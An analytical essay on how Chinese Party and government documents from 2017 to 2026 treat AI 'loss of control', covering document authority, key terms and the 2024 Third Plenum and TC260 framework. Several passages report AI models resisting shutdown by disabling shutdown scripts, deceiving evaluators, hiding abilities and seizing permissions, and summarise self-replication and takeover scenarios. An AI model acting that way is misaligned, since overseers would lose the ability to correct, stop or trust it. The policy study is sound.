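# Loss of control in China's official AI safety documents

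## How Chinese official documents rank, and what they mean by loss of control

Since 2024 the Chinese Communist Party and the Chinese government have published a series of documents on artificial intelligence (AI) that raise the possibility of advanced systems escaping human control. Loss of control (*shikong*, 失控) means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, dates the first explicit official scenario to September 2024, when a standards committee under the internet regulator wrote that it could not rule out future AI acquiring resources on its own, copying itself and competing with humans for control. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control".

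Related language appears in a reform programme that the Party's Central Committee adopted in July 2024, the record of an April 2025 Politburo meeting, and two later editions of the committee's framework. It also appears in May 2026 guidelines for AI agents, which are systems that use tools to plan and carry out tasks with little step-by-step direction.

Observers disagree about how to interpret these documents. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, wrote that Beijing may be starting to give real weight to rhetoric that had been mostly symbolic. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is more suspicious, arguing that the Party's first concern is political control and that foreigners who see their own worries in Chinese "AI safety" partly misunderstand it. Some of this disagreement arises because translation obscures how much standing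 each document has and what two or three Chinese words mean.

### The ladder of authority

Chinese official texts carry political authority or legal force, and a text can have a great deal of one without the other. A Central Committee decision has the highest political authority, and every ministry and province must work towards it, but regulators cannot fine a company for falling short of it. A rule signed by the head of a single agency has far less political authority, but a company that breaks it can face penalties.

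The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) governs how legal documents rank. Its Article 3 formally links Party and legal authority by putting all legislation under the Party's leadership. The constitution ranks highest, followed by laws, the administrative regulations of the State Council (the cabinet), and the rules of individual departments. Guidelines, standards and frameworks fall outside these categories.

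| Kind of text | Who drafts and issues it | Whom it binds | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central Committee decision | A drafting group under the Party leadership; the Central Committee adopts it | Party bodies and members, hence nearly all officials | Third Plenum decision, July 2024 |
| Leader's speech, Politburo readout | The leader's staff; state media publish a text or summary | Officials, as a statement of the line | Xi's 2018 speech on AI |
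| Law | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee; the president signs | Everyone | No general AI law yet |
| Administrative regulation | The State Council; the premier signs | Everyone, within the limits of the laws | |
| Departmental rule | One agency or several together; their heads sign | Companies and people in the agency's field | Recommendation algorithm rules, 2021 |
| Guidelines, opinions, notices | One agency or several together | Lower officials; companies through what regulators expect | AI agent guidelines, May 2026 |
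| National standard | Technical committees draft; the state standards authorities issue | Everyone in scope if marked GB; nobody directly if GB/T (recommended) or GB/Z (guidance) | Content labelling standard, 2025 |
| Technical framework, practice guide | A technical committee | Nobody directly | AI Safety Governance Framework |

The Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, occasionally holds a "collective study session" in which an outside academic or government expert leads the discussion. CSIS, a Washington think tank that translates Party texts, describes the choice of topic as an important signal of what the leadership cares about. The public readout summarizes the general secretary's remarks, but it includes no transcript and usually no order to a particular agency.

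Xi's speeches work similarly. In 2018 he said that China must ensure AI is "safe, reliable and controllable", a formula that officials have repeated ever since. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, reads the sentence as giving policymakers a goal and leaving the details to them. Sheehan found no sign, as of 2023, that Xi was managing AI regulation himself as he had managed the pandemic lockdowns.

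The law limits what agencies lower in the hierarchy can do with such a goal. Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a department may not add to anyone's obligations unless a law, or a State Council regulation, decision or order, gives it grounds. The State Council can also annul a department's rule, as NPC Observer's *State Council Modernizes Mechanism for Overseeing Local Lawmaking and Administrative Rulemaking* explains. So a regulator needs such grounds to turn a Party phrase into a duty for companies. China has no general AI law that could provide them, and in 2025 the newsletter AI Safety in China interpreted the official legislative plans as showing no rush to pass one.

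Guidelines avoid the problem because they are informal. They are not law, although officials tend to treat them much like law. Three agencies (the internet regulator, the economic planner and the industry ministry) issued the May 2026 document on AI agents, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Press reports describe what it "requires" of developers, but that word may overstate the document's legal force.

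The letters before a Chinese standard's number show whether it is mandatory or recommended. Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards*, a vendor's compliance guide, lists the 2025 standard on labelling AI-generated content as mandatory and three other generative AI standards as recommended. Practice guides, such as the draft on OpenClaw-class agents reported in MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent*, have less formal weight than recommended standards.

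### The CAC, TC260 and the route from phrase to rule

Two bodies wrote or steered most of the texts that mention loss of control. The first is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet, data and AI. China Media Project places it directly under the Party's Central Propaganda Department, and Sheehan calls the control of online content its reason for existing. The agency now warning about runaway AI thus built its powers and habits on censorship. According to Sheehan, the CAC drafts a rule with experts borrowed from think tanks attached to other ministries, then brings those ministries in as co-signatories, which gives them a stake in the rule and gives the CAC more people to enforce it.

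TC260 is China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. UNIDIR's *Cyber Policy Portal Database* dates it to 2002 and links it to the Standardization Administration of China. In practice, the CAC is also closely involved. A CAC vice minister chaired the first meeting of TC260's second committee, according to USITO's *TC260 New Committee Opened To Foreign Participation*. SESEC (2026), a European project on Chinese standards, published the agenda for TC260's March 2026 plenary, which lists a CAC deputy director among the opening speakers.

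TC260 publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework in the same way, under CAC guidance and with many outside contributors. The national computer emergency response centre organised the work on the 2025 edition, according to the CAC announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, and Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgments. A sentence in the framework is therefore evidence of what a group of experts and companies could agree on and the regulator was willing to publish, and weaker evidence of what the Politburo thinks.

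The best-documented case of a phrase moving from Party rhetoric into a binding rule is "algorithmic recommendation" (算法推荐), which Sheehan (2024) traced through the state press in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*. The term emerged in 2017 during a Party backlash against Toutiao, a news app that used software instead of editors to choose what each reader saw. In December 2020, the Central Committee called for measures on recommendation algorithms in a long outline on law and society. The CAC published draft rules in August 2021, and nine bodies issued general guidance that September. In December, the CAC and three other agencies signed the final rules, which took effect in March 2022.

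The content changed along the way. A 2020 magazine article on the dangers facing delivery riders led to protections for workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm. In a companion regulation, Tencent got the alarming word "deepfakes" replaced with "deep synthesis". Sheehan concludes that mid-level officials, scholars, journalists and companies did most to shape the AI rules, contrary to the usual foreign picture of edicts from the top. A concern can therefore enter the system well below the Central Committee, and a Party text may ratify one that the bureaucracy already had.

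Standards offer a shorter route. In 2024 TC260 issued a document on the safety of generative AI that listed more than 30 risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated. The state standards authorities then released a draft national standard on the same subject, which CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The final versions of China's first national standards on AI security followed in 2025, but AI Safety in China noted that they still dealt with present harms and did not cover frontier risks, the severe dangers from the most capable models. Unlike harmful content, loss of control had not yet entered the national standards. Outlook India reported that by September 2026 officials had begun drafting a mandatory standard on agent safety.

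### Anquan: safety and security in one word

English separates safety (protection from accidents and unintended harm) from security (protection from attackers, or of the state). Chinese uses *anquan* (安全) for both. The official English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* commits China to a vision of "sustainable security" and, a few lines later, to defusing AI "safety risks". The same passage appears in the Chinese text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which uses *anquan* in both places. The choice between "security" and "safety" was therefore the translator's, and another translator could have chosen differently.

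The choice can change what a foreign reader thinks has happened. China Media Project examined the generative AI standards that took effect in November 2025, which require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, refresh it every month, and guard against 31 "main safety and security risks". Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, are first on the list. One set of sample questions, produced partly by a body that helped draft the standards, includes one that tests whether a model recognises that human rights advocacy can threaten state power. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed a public AI safety pledge in December 2024 contributed to the standards, and China Media Project infers that the pledge should be interpreted in light of them.

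That inference seems too strong. A company can help write censorship tests and also worry about systems it cannot switch off, and the overlap of names doesn't show which worry the pledge was about. Sheehan and Singer found both concerns in the 2025 framework, which keeps the Party's steady focus on content and covers weapons and loss of human control more fully than before. The word *anquan* alone doesn't show which concern is meant, so it helps to look at the harms listed under it.

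### Three things shikong can mean

*Shikong* combines "lose" and "control", and Chinese speakers use it for a skidding car as readily as for a machine pursuing its own goals. It has at least three uses in official AI texts.

One meaning of loss of control is escape, in which an AI seeks power, evades oversight or resists being shut down. The 2024 scenario of a self-copying system competing with humans for control is an example. Another is in a box in Framework 3.0, where TC260 cites industry reports of models that refused an instruction to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script to continue their task. A keyword search for *shikong* (失控) would miss this box, whose heading refers to "unexpected autonomous behaviour". It would also miss a passage elsewhere in the framework about AI "breaking away from human control" (脱离人类控制).

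Another meaning is malfunction. The agent guidelines of May 2026 list "operational loss of control" beside data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities. The other items on the list suggest that this means an agent making mistakes at work, such as deleting the wrong files or spending money without approval. TC260 also uses the term this way for robots, where a single machine out of control (单体失控) in a warehouse or on a production line may set off failures in others. These dangers are real, but an engineer can usually stop the machine. Some passages cover more than one meaning. Framework 3.0 calls for action against "loss of control of agent behaviour" and, in the same paragraph, for AI to always remain under human control.

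The remaining use concerns people and states, and describes the technology, or knowledge of it, escaping the control of those who are supposed to govern it. Sheehan and Singer report that the 2025 framework applies "loss of control" to knowledge about missiles and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which its drafters worry extremists could acquire. The *Global Times*, a Party newspaper, used the phrase more broadly in September 2026, when it argued that shutting China out of AI innovation would raise the risks of "loss of control in global AI development" (quoted in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*).

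Sheehan and Singer point out that the meanings can merge in Party thinking, describing the fear that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party’s—control". Sometimes there is too little context to tell which meaning is intended. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman spoke that same month of safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", then mentioned abuse and misuse, which leaves any of these meanings possible.

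### Misalignment and its nearest Chinese terms

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims that differ from those its developers or users intended. It is one possible cause of loss of control, but either can occur without the other. People can still switch off a misaligned chatbot, while the owner of a well-aligned agent may lose control of it if someone steals its credentials.

Chinese engineers translate "alignment" directly as *duiqi* (对齐). In Framework 3.0, TC260 lists "insufficient safety alignment" (安全对齐不充分) in training as a reason a model may fail to internalise safety rules. A separate entry, "behaviour departing from expectations" (行为偏离预期), is the closest match for misalignment as English-speaking researchers discuss it. It describes a model that, to finish a task, breaks rules, takes permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceives its evaluators, hides its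 abilities or refuses instructions. Because the term covers only a system's behaviour, it doesn't show whether the drafters accept the idea of AI systems with aims of their own.

*Duiqi* also has some of the ambiguity of *anquan*. In the same framework, TC260 warns that false or biased training data can harm a model's "values alignment" and lead it to output illegal information. In China, illegal information includes much political speech, so a company that reports progress on alignment may have made its model comply better with censorship.

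### Five questions for judging priority

Five questions help in judging how much a document's authors care about loss of control, which the text's meaning alone does not settle. Does the document name the danger? Does it give a named body a duty? Can anyone enforce that duty? Have money and staff been assigned to it? Has anyone suffered a loss because of it?

Whether a document names a risk matters because Chinese officials take their cues from wording, so analysts compare each text with its predecessor. AI Safety in China judged the 2025 Politburo readout more serious than earlier ones because of a short phrase about monitoring, early warning and emergency response, where earlier texts had been vaguer. Omissions are harder to interpret because Party documents are terse by convention. A decision that covers the whole economy may give AI a single clause, so brevity does not show indifference.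 The technical frameworks are much more inclusive. Sheehan and Singer counted nearly thirty risks in the 2025 edition, and drafters can easily add another to such a list, so a risk's inclusion is weak evidence of concern about it.

A duty assigned to a named body is better evidence, since someone then has to report on it. It can still mislead, because Chinese agencies compete for authority, and one may want to be in charge of loss-of-control work for the status it brings, then do little of it. A published text that names no responsible body can also mislead, because an internal document sometimes assigns the work.

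Whether a Chinese document is legally binding is an unreliable guide to its practical force. In *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (陈, 2026), an interview published by the state broadcaster CCTV, the law scholar Wen Yuheng agreed that the framework is guidance, not mandatory law, but added that regulators can measure companies against it. Standards can work similarly. According to China Media Project, a developer must file a model with the CAC and meet its standards before launching it legally. A company waiting for that approval has little freedom to ignore a standard, even one that is formally only recommended. Binding rules can also be weakened between the draft and the final version. The CAC's 2023 draft on generative AI required training data and outputs to be "true and accurate", but Sheehan notes that the final version was significantly less restrictive.

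Unlike official statements, spending and staffing show what officials will give up for an aim, but they are hard to count. A budget line for AI *anquan* may pay for content filters or network defence rather than work on loss of control. Companies and institutes also lend experts to TC260, and no state budget includes their work. Visible spending could therefore overstate or understate official concern about loss of control.

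The most persuasive evidence, when it exists, is a concrete consequence, such as a developer delaying a model, a regulator blocking a release, or an official losing a post. But the consequence has to result from concern about loss of control. Sheehan reports that some companies had to make more than five separate filings for one app under the CAC's algorithm registry, a real burden that mainly served information control. A lack of visible consequences is ambiguous, because a regulator may have settled a case in private or may not yet have met a model it thought dangerous enough to stop.

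## From the 2017 AI plan to the Third Plenum decision of July 2024

### Early wording on control, 2017 to 2023

In July 2017 the State Council published the New Generation AI Development Plan, China's first national strategy for the technology. The plan already called for research on general AI. China Brief (2025), a Jamestown Foundation publication, points to its lines about the mathematical theory of general AI and about systems that generalise well and can explain their results. The plan listed the dangers of AI as changes in employment, damage to law and social ethics, invasion of privacy and challenges to the norms of international relations, but did not discuss what would happen if people could no longer control a general AI system. It directed officials to concentrate on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the long term.

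The plan also contains the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable", which Xi used at a Politburo study session the following year. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, argues from the context that "controllable" referred to national security and China's sovereign control over AI, rather than to human control of AI systems, as the word might suggest. In that sense, a country's AI industry is not controllable if it depends on foreign chips and software, even if its models follow instructions reliably.

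The 2017 plan calls on the state to "establish an AI safety supervision and evaluation system" (建立人工智能安全监管和评估体系), in a heading directly relevant to the Third Plenum decision of July 2024. The paragraph under that heading covers risk assessment, early warning, and AI's effects on national security and state secrets.

The earliest official wording on human control that Sheehan found is in the ethical norms for AI that an expert committee of the science ministry issued in September 2021. One of the six norms includes a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Under the rest of that norm, users should be free to decline an AI service, leave an interaction or stop the system at any time. The right to stop a system is a modest kind of human control, and it assumes that the system will stop. Sheehan describes the norms as soft law from a single ministry, which did not necessarily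 represent the leadership's views.

By then, some Chinese scientists were making a much stronger claim. Gao Wen, who had led the 2018 study session, co-wrote a 2021 paper on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each generation speeds up the next. Gao and his co-authors expected the outcome to be catastrophic unless people took countermeasures. Sheehan took the paper as a sign of what influential scientists thought, but found it unclear whether the government was listening.

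The Politburo held its quarterly meeting on the economy in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. The readout has one sentence on AI, which tells officials to value the development of general AI, foster an environment for innovation and "attach importance to preventing risks" (重视防范风险). The sentence before it is about electric cars, charging points and the power grid. The readout names no specific risk and does not mention human control. "General AI" (通用人工智能) may also mean something less dramatic than the English term suggests. A Party study guide of 2024 applies it to the large models and generative AI that companies were already selling, whereas English-speaking researchers usually mean a future system that can match people at most mental work.

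Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme (Liu and Xu, 2025, *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践*). The Initiative calls on organisations that develop AI to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", nearly the wording of the 2021 norms. In the same sentence, it calls on them to make their systems easier to explain and predict and their data more accurate. Sheehan considers the phrase about human control a principle that the top leadership had now endorsed. No earlier text from the leadership had come so close to the idea of losing control of AI.

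The Initiative was still a diplomatic text, which bound no company and offered no way to check whether a developer had met the goal. Chinese institutions also did not always treat human control as its main point. The preface to *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on AI risk from CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry, cites the Initiative's aim of making AI safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer, but leaves out the line about human control.

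A few weeks after the Initiative, a vice minister of science attended the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit, where China signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier risks. Sheehan notes that the declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories. Chinese officials had a separate reason to sign, since they had often complained that other countries might shut them out of international rule-making.

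### The two passages in the decision

The Central Committee adopted the Third Plenum decision on 18 July 2024 and published it three days later. It has 60 articles in 15 chapters and, by the official count, more than 300 measures. CSIS's *Third Plenum Hot Takes*, a collection of first reactions, cites a Party website for the claim that the text went through 38 drafts.

The CPC Central Committee's *Further Deepening Reform Comprehensively to Advance Chinese Modernization* (2024) lists AI, in a chapter on the economy, among the strategic industries that the state wants to develop. Two other passages concern AI governance, one on generative AI and the other on safety. China Media Project translated the passage on generative AI, and the English wording of the safety passage comes from the Party's own translation.

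| | Generative AI | AI safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 完善生成式人工智能发展和管理机制 | 建立人工智能安全监管制度 |
| English | "improve the development and management mechanism of generative artificial intelligence" | "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" |
| Chapter | 10, on culture, in the article on governing the internet | 13, on national security, in the article on public safety |
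| Beside | Management of online news and public opinion; protection of minors online | Disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and medicines, biosecurity, cybersecurity |

The Third Plenum decision called on officials to "improve" (完善) the management of generative AI, for which the CAC had issued binding measures in 2023, but to "establish" (建立) a system for AI safety. The drafters apparently did not count the 2023 measures as such a system. It also follows that nobody had yet built the supervision system called for in the 2017 plan, or at least that the leadership did not think anyone had. The 2024 clause repeats the 2017 plan's heading almost character for character, but leaves out the words "and evaluation". The Central Committee had given a seven-year-old call a much higher political rank.

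The safety clause is twelve characters long. It does not define AI safety or name an agency to run the system. It has no deadline of its own, although the Party set 2029 as the date for completing all the decision's measures.

### What the placement implies

Sheehan infers that the drafters had in mind large threats to public safety, comparable to an industrial accident or an epidemic, because they put AI beside disasters, unsafe food and biological hazards. He is also confident that the clause does not refer to chatbot content, because the chapter on culture covers that subject separately.

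A comparison with Xi's report to the 2022 Party congress supports the first inference. The report's public safety section covered workplace accidents, disasters, food and medicines, biosecurity and personal data, but not AI. Elsewhere, the report described AI as a source of growth, in a line quoted in Yang (2024), *习近平关于人工智能重要论述的形成逻辑、核心要义及实践方略*. The 2024 decision kept most of the public safety list but replaced personal data with cybersecurity and AI. Adding AI to an established list is a better sign of new concern than the same phrase would be in a text without such a list.

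Sheehan's confidence about content seems less justified. In Chinese, the safety clause is the second half of a sentence whose first half is about strengthening the cybersecurity system. The two halves replaced an item on personal data, which is largely the CAC's responsibility, as is cybersecurity. The clause could therefore as easily refer to the CAC's usual work as to a danger like epidemics. When the agency's director, Zhuang Rongwen, discussed the decision with the state news agency Xinhua in August 2024, he promised standards for safety testing and emergency response. According to AI Safety in China, the misuses he wanted to prevent were leaks of personal information, fake information and violations of intellectual property. Of these, fake information is a content problem. However, the interview was about cyberspace, so Zhuang may have been thinking of the decision's passage on generative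 AI instead.

Jude Blanchette, a China specialist writing in the CSIS collection, interprets the whole chapter more politically. He notes that a chapter on national security was new in such a decision, and argues that "national security" means the security of the Party's rule. He quotes a 2021 article on the website of the Party's Organization Department that calls political security the "heart" of national security. This explains why the Party wanted the chapter, but it explains less about the decision's article that lists AI with floods, factory accidents and tainted medicine. The Party has political reasons to prevent these too, since disasters embarrass it, but they would hurt people under any government.

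The neighbouring items on the list do not show which AI accident the drafters feared. A list of public dangers could equally include a system that escapes human control, a software failure in a power grid, or a terrorist who uses a chatbot to help make a pathogen.

### The study guide and its authors

The Party issues reading material with its major decisions so that officials know how to interpret them. Xinhua's *CPC plenum documents, study guides released* (2024) announced five books on the plenum within days of the decision's publication. Work units assigned the material widely. For example, Beijing Institute of Technology (2024) included the decision, the meeting's communiqué and Xi's explanation of the decision in an August study pack on professional ethics for its teachers. The communiqué, the short summary that most people would have seen first, mentions public safety governance but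 not AI.

At least two of the explanatory books are easy to confuse. One, described in CSIS's *Guidebook on the Resolution of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) Central Committee*, collects essays by State Councillors and ministers. The other, Study Press' *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, contains the explanation of the AI clause that CSIS translated, as the answer to question 97. Teams at two publishing houses compiled it, one belonging to the Party's Propaganda Department and the other to its Organization Department, which manages officials' careers. CSIS's introduction names no individual author.

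The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) said that Xi had reportedly edited the guide himself. *AI Policy in China*, a talk by Ng, a researcher at the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, named him as a co-editor with other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's innermost leadership. Xi chaired the group that drafted the decision, so an editor's credit on the official study material would not be surprising. Such a credit would show that the leadership approved the book, but it would be poor evidence that Xi wrote or chose the words of one answer among a hundred.

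The answer gives three reasons for a regulatory system. The first is that AI is developing quickly and the state should reduce the risks in advance. The second is that good economic growth depends on dealing with hazards during development rather than afterwards. The third is that China needs rules at home if it is to help lead rule-making abroad.

The answer does not mention loss of control or use the word for it, *shikong* (失控). It contains no account of AI systems deceiving people, copying themselves or resisting a shutdown, and no warning that AI could kill people on a large scale or end human life. The harms it names are to jobs, law and social ethics, privacy and international norms. Some of its wording is broad enough to cover worse harms. It refers to security risks that are hard to foresee, and includes a request for officials to look for loopholes and blind spots in each "disruptive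 innovation".

The compilers took the four named harms nearly word for word from the State Council's 2017 plan, written five years before ChatGPT, along with the advice on "forward-looking prevention" and minimising risk. Ng cited this advice when she described the plenum as a sign of concern among top leaders. The copying makes it hard to treat the answer as a fresh statement about frontier AI. It does not prove indifference, though, because Party writers routinely reuse approved phrases, and these may have gained a new meaning.

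The Economist quoted two passages that sound more alarming in its English version than in the original Chinese. In one, China should "abandon uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety". The word rendered as "uninhibited" is *cufang* (粗放), an economist's term for growth that comes from using more land, labour and capital instead of using them better. CSIS translated the phrase as "extensive growth". The phrase appears in a paragraph on the quality of China's development, after a warning against "development first, governance later" that resembles the standard Chinese complaint about industrial pollution. The compilers were applying that lesson to AI, so The Economist had the subject right, but they were not describing an AI that grows without limit.

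The Economist translates the other passage as saying that AI determines "the fate of all mankind", while CSIS translates the phrase as "tied to the destiny of all mankind". The verb, *youguan* (攸关), means that one thing bears closely on another. The compilers seem to have adapted the phrase from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which uses it to describe the governance of AI. The phrase introduces their third reason, and the next sentences discuss American standards, European law and the British summit. It could refer to a danger to humanity, but the compilers do not explicitly describe one.

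The compilers also left out the Initiative's line about AI always remaining under human control, which suited the purpose better and had Xi's authority behind it. In the answer, they praise the Initiative and summarise it as a call for AI that serves people, for equality and for mutual benefit.

### How observers read the clause in 2024

China Media Project concluded that AI safety had "moved rapidly up the Party's agenda", citing recent statements by Politburo members and prominent scientists that AI might have disastrous effects on humanity. The Economist called the plenum Xi's clearest signal so far that he took seriously the "doomers", who believe that AI could destroy humanity. Ng was more cautious about what would follow, but called the clause "one of the strongest public signals" of worry at the top of the system.

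The scientists had the standing to be heard. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University has won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and Xue Lan chaired the committee behind the ethical norms of 2021. In May 2024 both co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which includes an "irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems" among the dangers. In June, Xi wrote to Yao, praising his work. In July, according to The Economist, Yao said that AI posed a greater existential risk than nuclear or biological weapons.

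Some of these ideas had reached official bodies. In a February 2024 document, TC260 had told developers to pay attention to deception and self-replication. On 17 July, while the Central Committee was in session, Xinhua published an article, drawing on the paper by Bengio and colleagues, about AI agents that might deceive people, subvert safety measures and escape human control. After the plenum, an opinion article in the *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models controllable. Sheehan found it more explicit about frontier risks than the official explanation. It is the best evidence that someone close to the leadership connected the clause with the most capable models.

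The scientists had influence, state media printed their warnings, and a clause on AI safety appeared soon after, but no public record shows that the drafters acted on those warnings. The clause's wording suggests that they did not. Scientists were openly using the word *shikong*. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) reports a September 2024 statement in which Yao and foreign colleagues warned that misuse or loss of control could be catastrophic for all humanity. The drafters instead used a phrase that the State Council had coined in 2017. Because the phrase is that old, The Economist's remark that the plenum called for monitoring AI safety "for the first time" can be true only of plenum documents, and China Media Project's dating of the idea of a supervision system to the 2023 Initiative is also too late.

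None of the seven contributors to the CSIS collection mentioned AI safety, though they were writing within days of the decision and mostly about economics. Two of them, Daniel Rosen and Logan Wright, complained that the decision as a whole stated Beijing's goals without explaining how it would achieve them. Sheehan thought the AI safety clause was significant but concluded that neither the risks in question nor the planned form of oversight was clear.

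The clause's shortness is a weak reason to dismiss it, because Party decisions are terse about nearly everything. Biosecurity gets only one brief sentence in the same article. The lack of a definition matters more, because it let each institution interpret the clause in terms of its own work. Zhuang, at the internet regulator, spoke of leaks and fake information. In *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China*, Zhang and Li (2025), economists at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, presented the new system as both a response to risk and a way to release new economic growth. Yang, a professor of Marxism in Shanghai, sorted Xi's statements on AI under the headings of strategic opportunity, technological empowerment, ethical norms and people's livelihoods. Loss of control could fit under ethical norms, but Yang gave it no heading of its own.

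By naming no responsible agency, the clause also avoided choosing between government bodies that disagreed about AI safety, and each could claim to be carrying it out. The Economist reported that the industry ministry pressed for safety tests while the science ministry and the economic planners wanted faster development. It blamed these disagreements for the removal of a national AI law from the government's work agenda that year. Yin Hejun, the science minister, had used an old Party slogan to argue that development was China's greatest source of security.

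The decision supports the claim that AI safety had risen on the agenda, if "AI safety" means treating AI as a general public danger that the state should supervise. The addition to the list from 2022 and the document's rank are good evidence of this. Neither the decision nor the guide contains the evidence needed to support The Economist's claim about what Xi personally feared. In a DigiChina *Forum* on Xi's speech at the Shanghai AI conference two years after the plenum, contributors identified the speech as his first known use of "loss of control" about AI in particular, but they doubted that he meant the same thing by it as AI safety researchers abroad.

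## The first AI Safety Governance Framework, September 2024

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), or Framework 1.0, came out seven weeks after the Party published the Third Plenum decision. It covers the dangers of AI much more fully than the decision, which left "AI safety" undefined. The framework has 26 pages of text and a closing table that matches each risk, including AI escaping human control, to measures against it.

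### Principles, risks, measures and guidelines

The framework opens with four principles. The first is to encourage innovation while acting on risks to national security, the public interest or individual rights. The others are to adjust measures as the technology changes, combine technical safeguards with management, and cooperate with other countries. None concerns human control of AI. In a later edition, TC260 added a fifth principle on preventing loss of control.

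The framework lists 26 risks in two classes. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology, and application risks come mainly from how people use it.

| Class | Subclass | Risks | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inherent | Models and algorithms | 6 | Outputs nobody can explain, bias, invented facts |
| Inherent | Data | 4 | Illegal collection, poisoned training data, leaks |
| Inherent | Systems | 3 | Backdoors, foreign restrictions on chips and software |
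| Application | Cyberspace | 5 | False or illegal content, automated cyberattacks |
| Application | Real world | 3 | Failures in traffic or medicine, crime, weapons |
| Application | Cognitive | 2 | "Information cocoons", cognitive warfare |
| Application | Ethical | 3 | Discrimination, upheaval in the social order, uncontrollable AI |

Geopolitechs describes a third class in this edition, "derivative" risks, but that class belongs to the later ones.

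The rest of the framework is about what to do. It follows the technical measures with ten broader governance measures, such as labelling AI output and training specialists, and then guidelines for four groups. Developers should test their models regularly and write detailed reports on the results. Companies that provide AI services should monitor risks in real time and report incidents to the authorities. Government departments and other users in key sectors should audit their systems, and members of the public should read the terms of service and protect children from addiction.

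DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) notes that the framework's drafters sorted risks by kind but did not grade them by severity, whereas the European Union's AI Act has four risk levels. The drafters therefore did not say directly which risks worried them most.

### The loss-of-control passage

The framework lists AI escaping human control last among its 26 risks, under the heading "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". The one-sentence entry, in TC260's English version, says rapid progress brings a risk of AI "autonomously acquiring external resources, conducting self-replication", becoming self-aware, "seeking for external power, and attempting to seize control from humans". The framework does not explain how a system might come to do this or how soon.

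The tone depends partly on the translation. In the Reuters version printed by The Straits Times, the drafters say only that such behaviour could not be ruled out, and they describe AI as competing with humans for control, not trying to seize it. TC260's own English translation is more alarming on both points, though its rough grammar suggests this is due more to haste than to intent.

TC260's framework puts the sentence on loss of control in the ethical subclass, after discrimination and changes in traditional views on employment, fertility and education. The science ministry's 2021 norms had also treated human control as a matter of ethics, but this is still an odd place for the most extreme AI danger. An AI that took control from humans would be a "real-world" danger at least as much as a faulty traffic system, and it could happen without anyone misusing the AI. The placement also differs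 from that of the Central Committee, which had listed AI safety beside disasters and epidemics.

The framework's English text uses the phrase "loss of control" in a separate entry about AI in finance, energy, traffic and medicine. There it means a system failing after improper use or an outside attack, which is the malfunction sense of *shikong*. Searching the English text for the phrase therefore leads to a different risk from the one discussed here.

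The framework's measures are better evidence of the drafters' priorities than the lengths of its risk entries, because the measures show what the drafters wanted someone to do. The entries differ too little in length to indicate much. In English, the entry on uncontrollable AI has about 30 words. The entry on content, which lists "ideological security" among the things AI output can threaten, has more than 50. The entry on cognitive warfare, meaning the use of fake news and social media bots to sway opinion and interfere in other countries, has 60. The four entries on data have about 160 words between them, and another entry covers staff who type work secrets into chatbots.

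### Measures against loss of control

The closing table lists one technical measure for this risk. AI systems in government departments, critical infrastructure and fields that directly affect public safety or health should have efficient "emergency management and control measures". These could include an off switch, although TC260 does not mention one. The measure covers organisations that use AI for important work, but not a laboratory training its most capable model. It would also do little against the scenario in the risk entry, because a hospital that shuts down its own system cannot shut down copies elsewhere. The table lists the same measure for upheaval in the traditional social order, so TC260 probably did not design it with runaway AI in mind.

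The framework includes other measures that could help with loss of control, but it does not connect them with that risk. It calls for making AI easier to explain and predict, for research to prevent harm from "unintended decisions made by AI systems", and for emergency plans and drills. Its table matches the explainability research to flaws in models and algorithms, and the emergency plans to backdoors, weak computing infrastructure and broken supply chains.

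The proposal closest to a control on frontier models would register AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" pass a certain threshold, along with systems in certain industries, and require protection throughout their life cycle. The table applies this to all 13 application risks, including loss of control. TC260 does not give a figure for the threshold or explain what the protection should achieve. DLA Piper interprets the proposal as requiring official assessment and approval only for registered systems, whereas regulators at the time required it for all systems. Companies might therefore have welcomed the proposal as lighter regulation.

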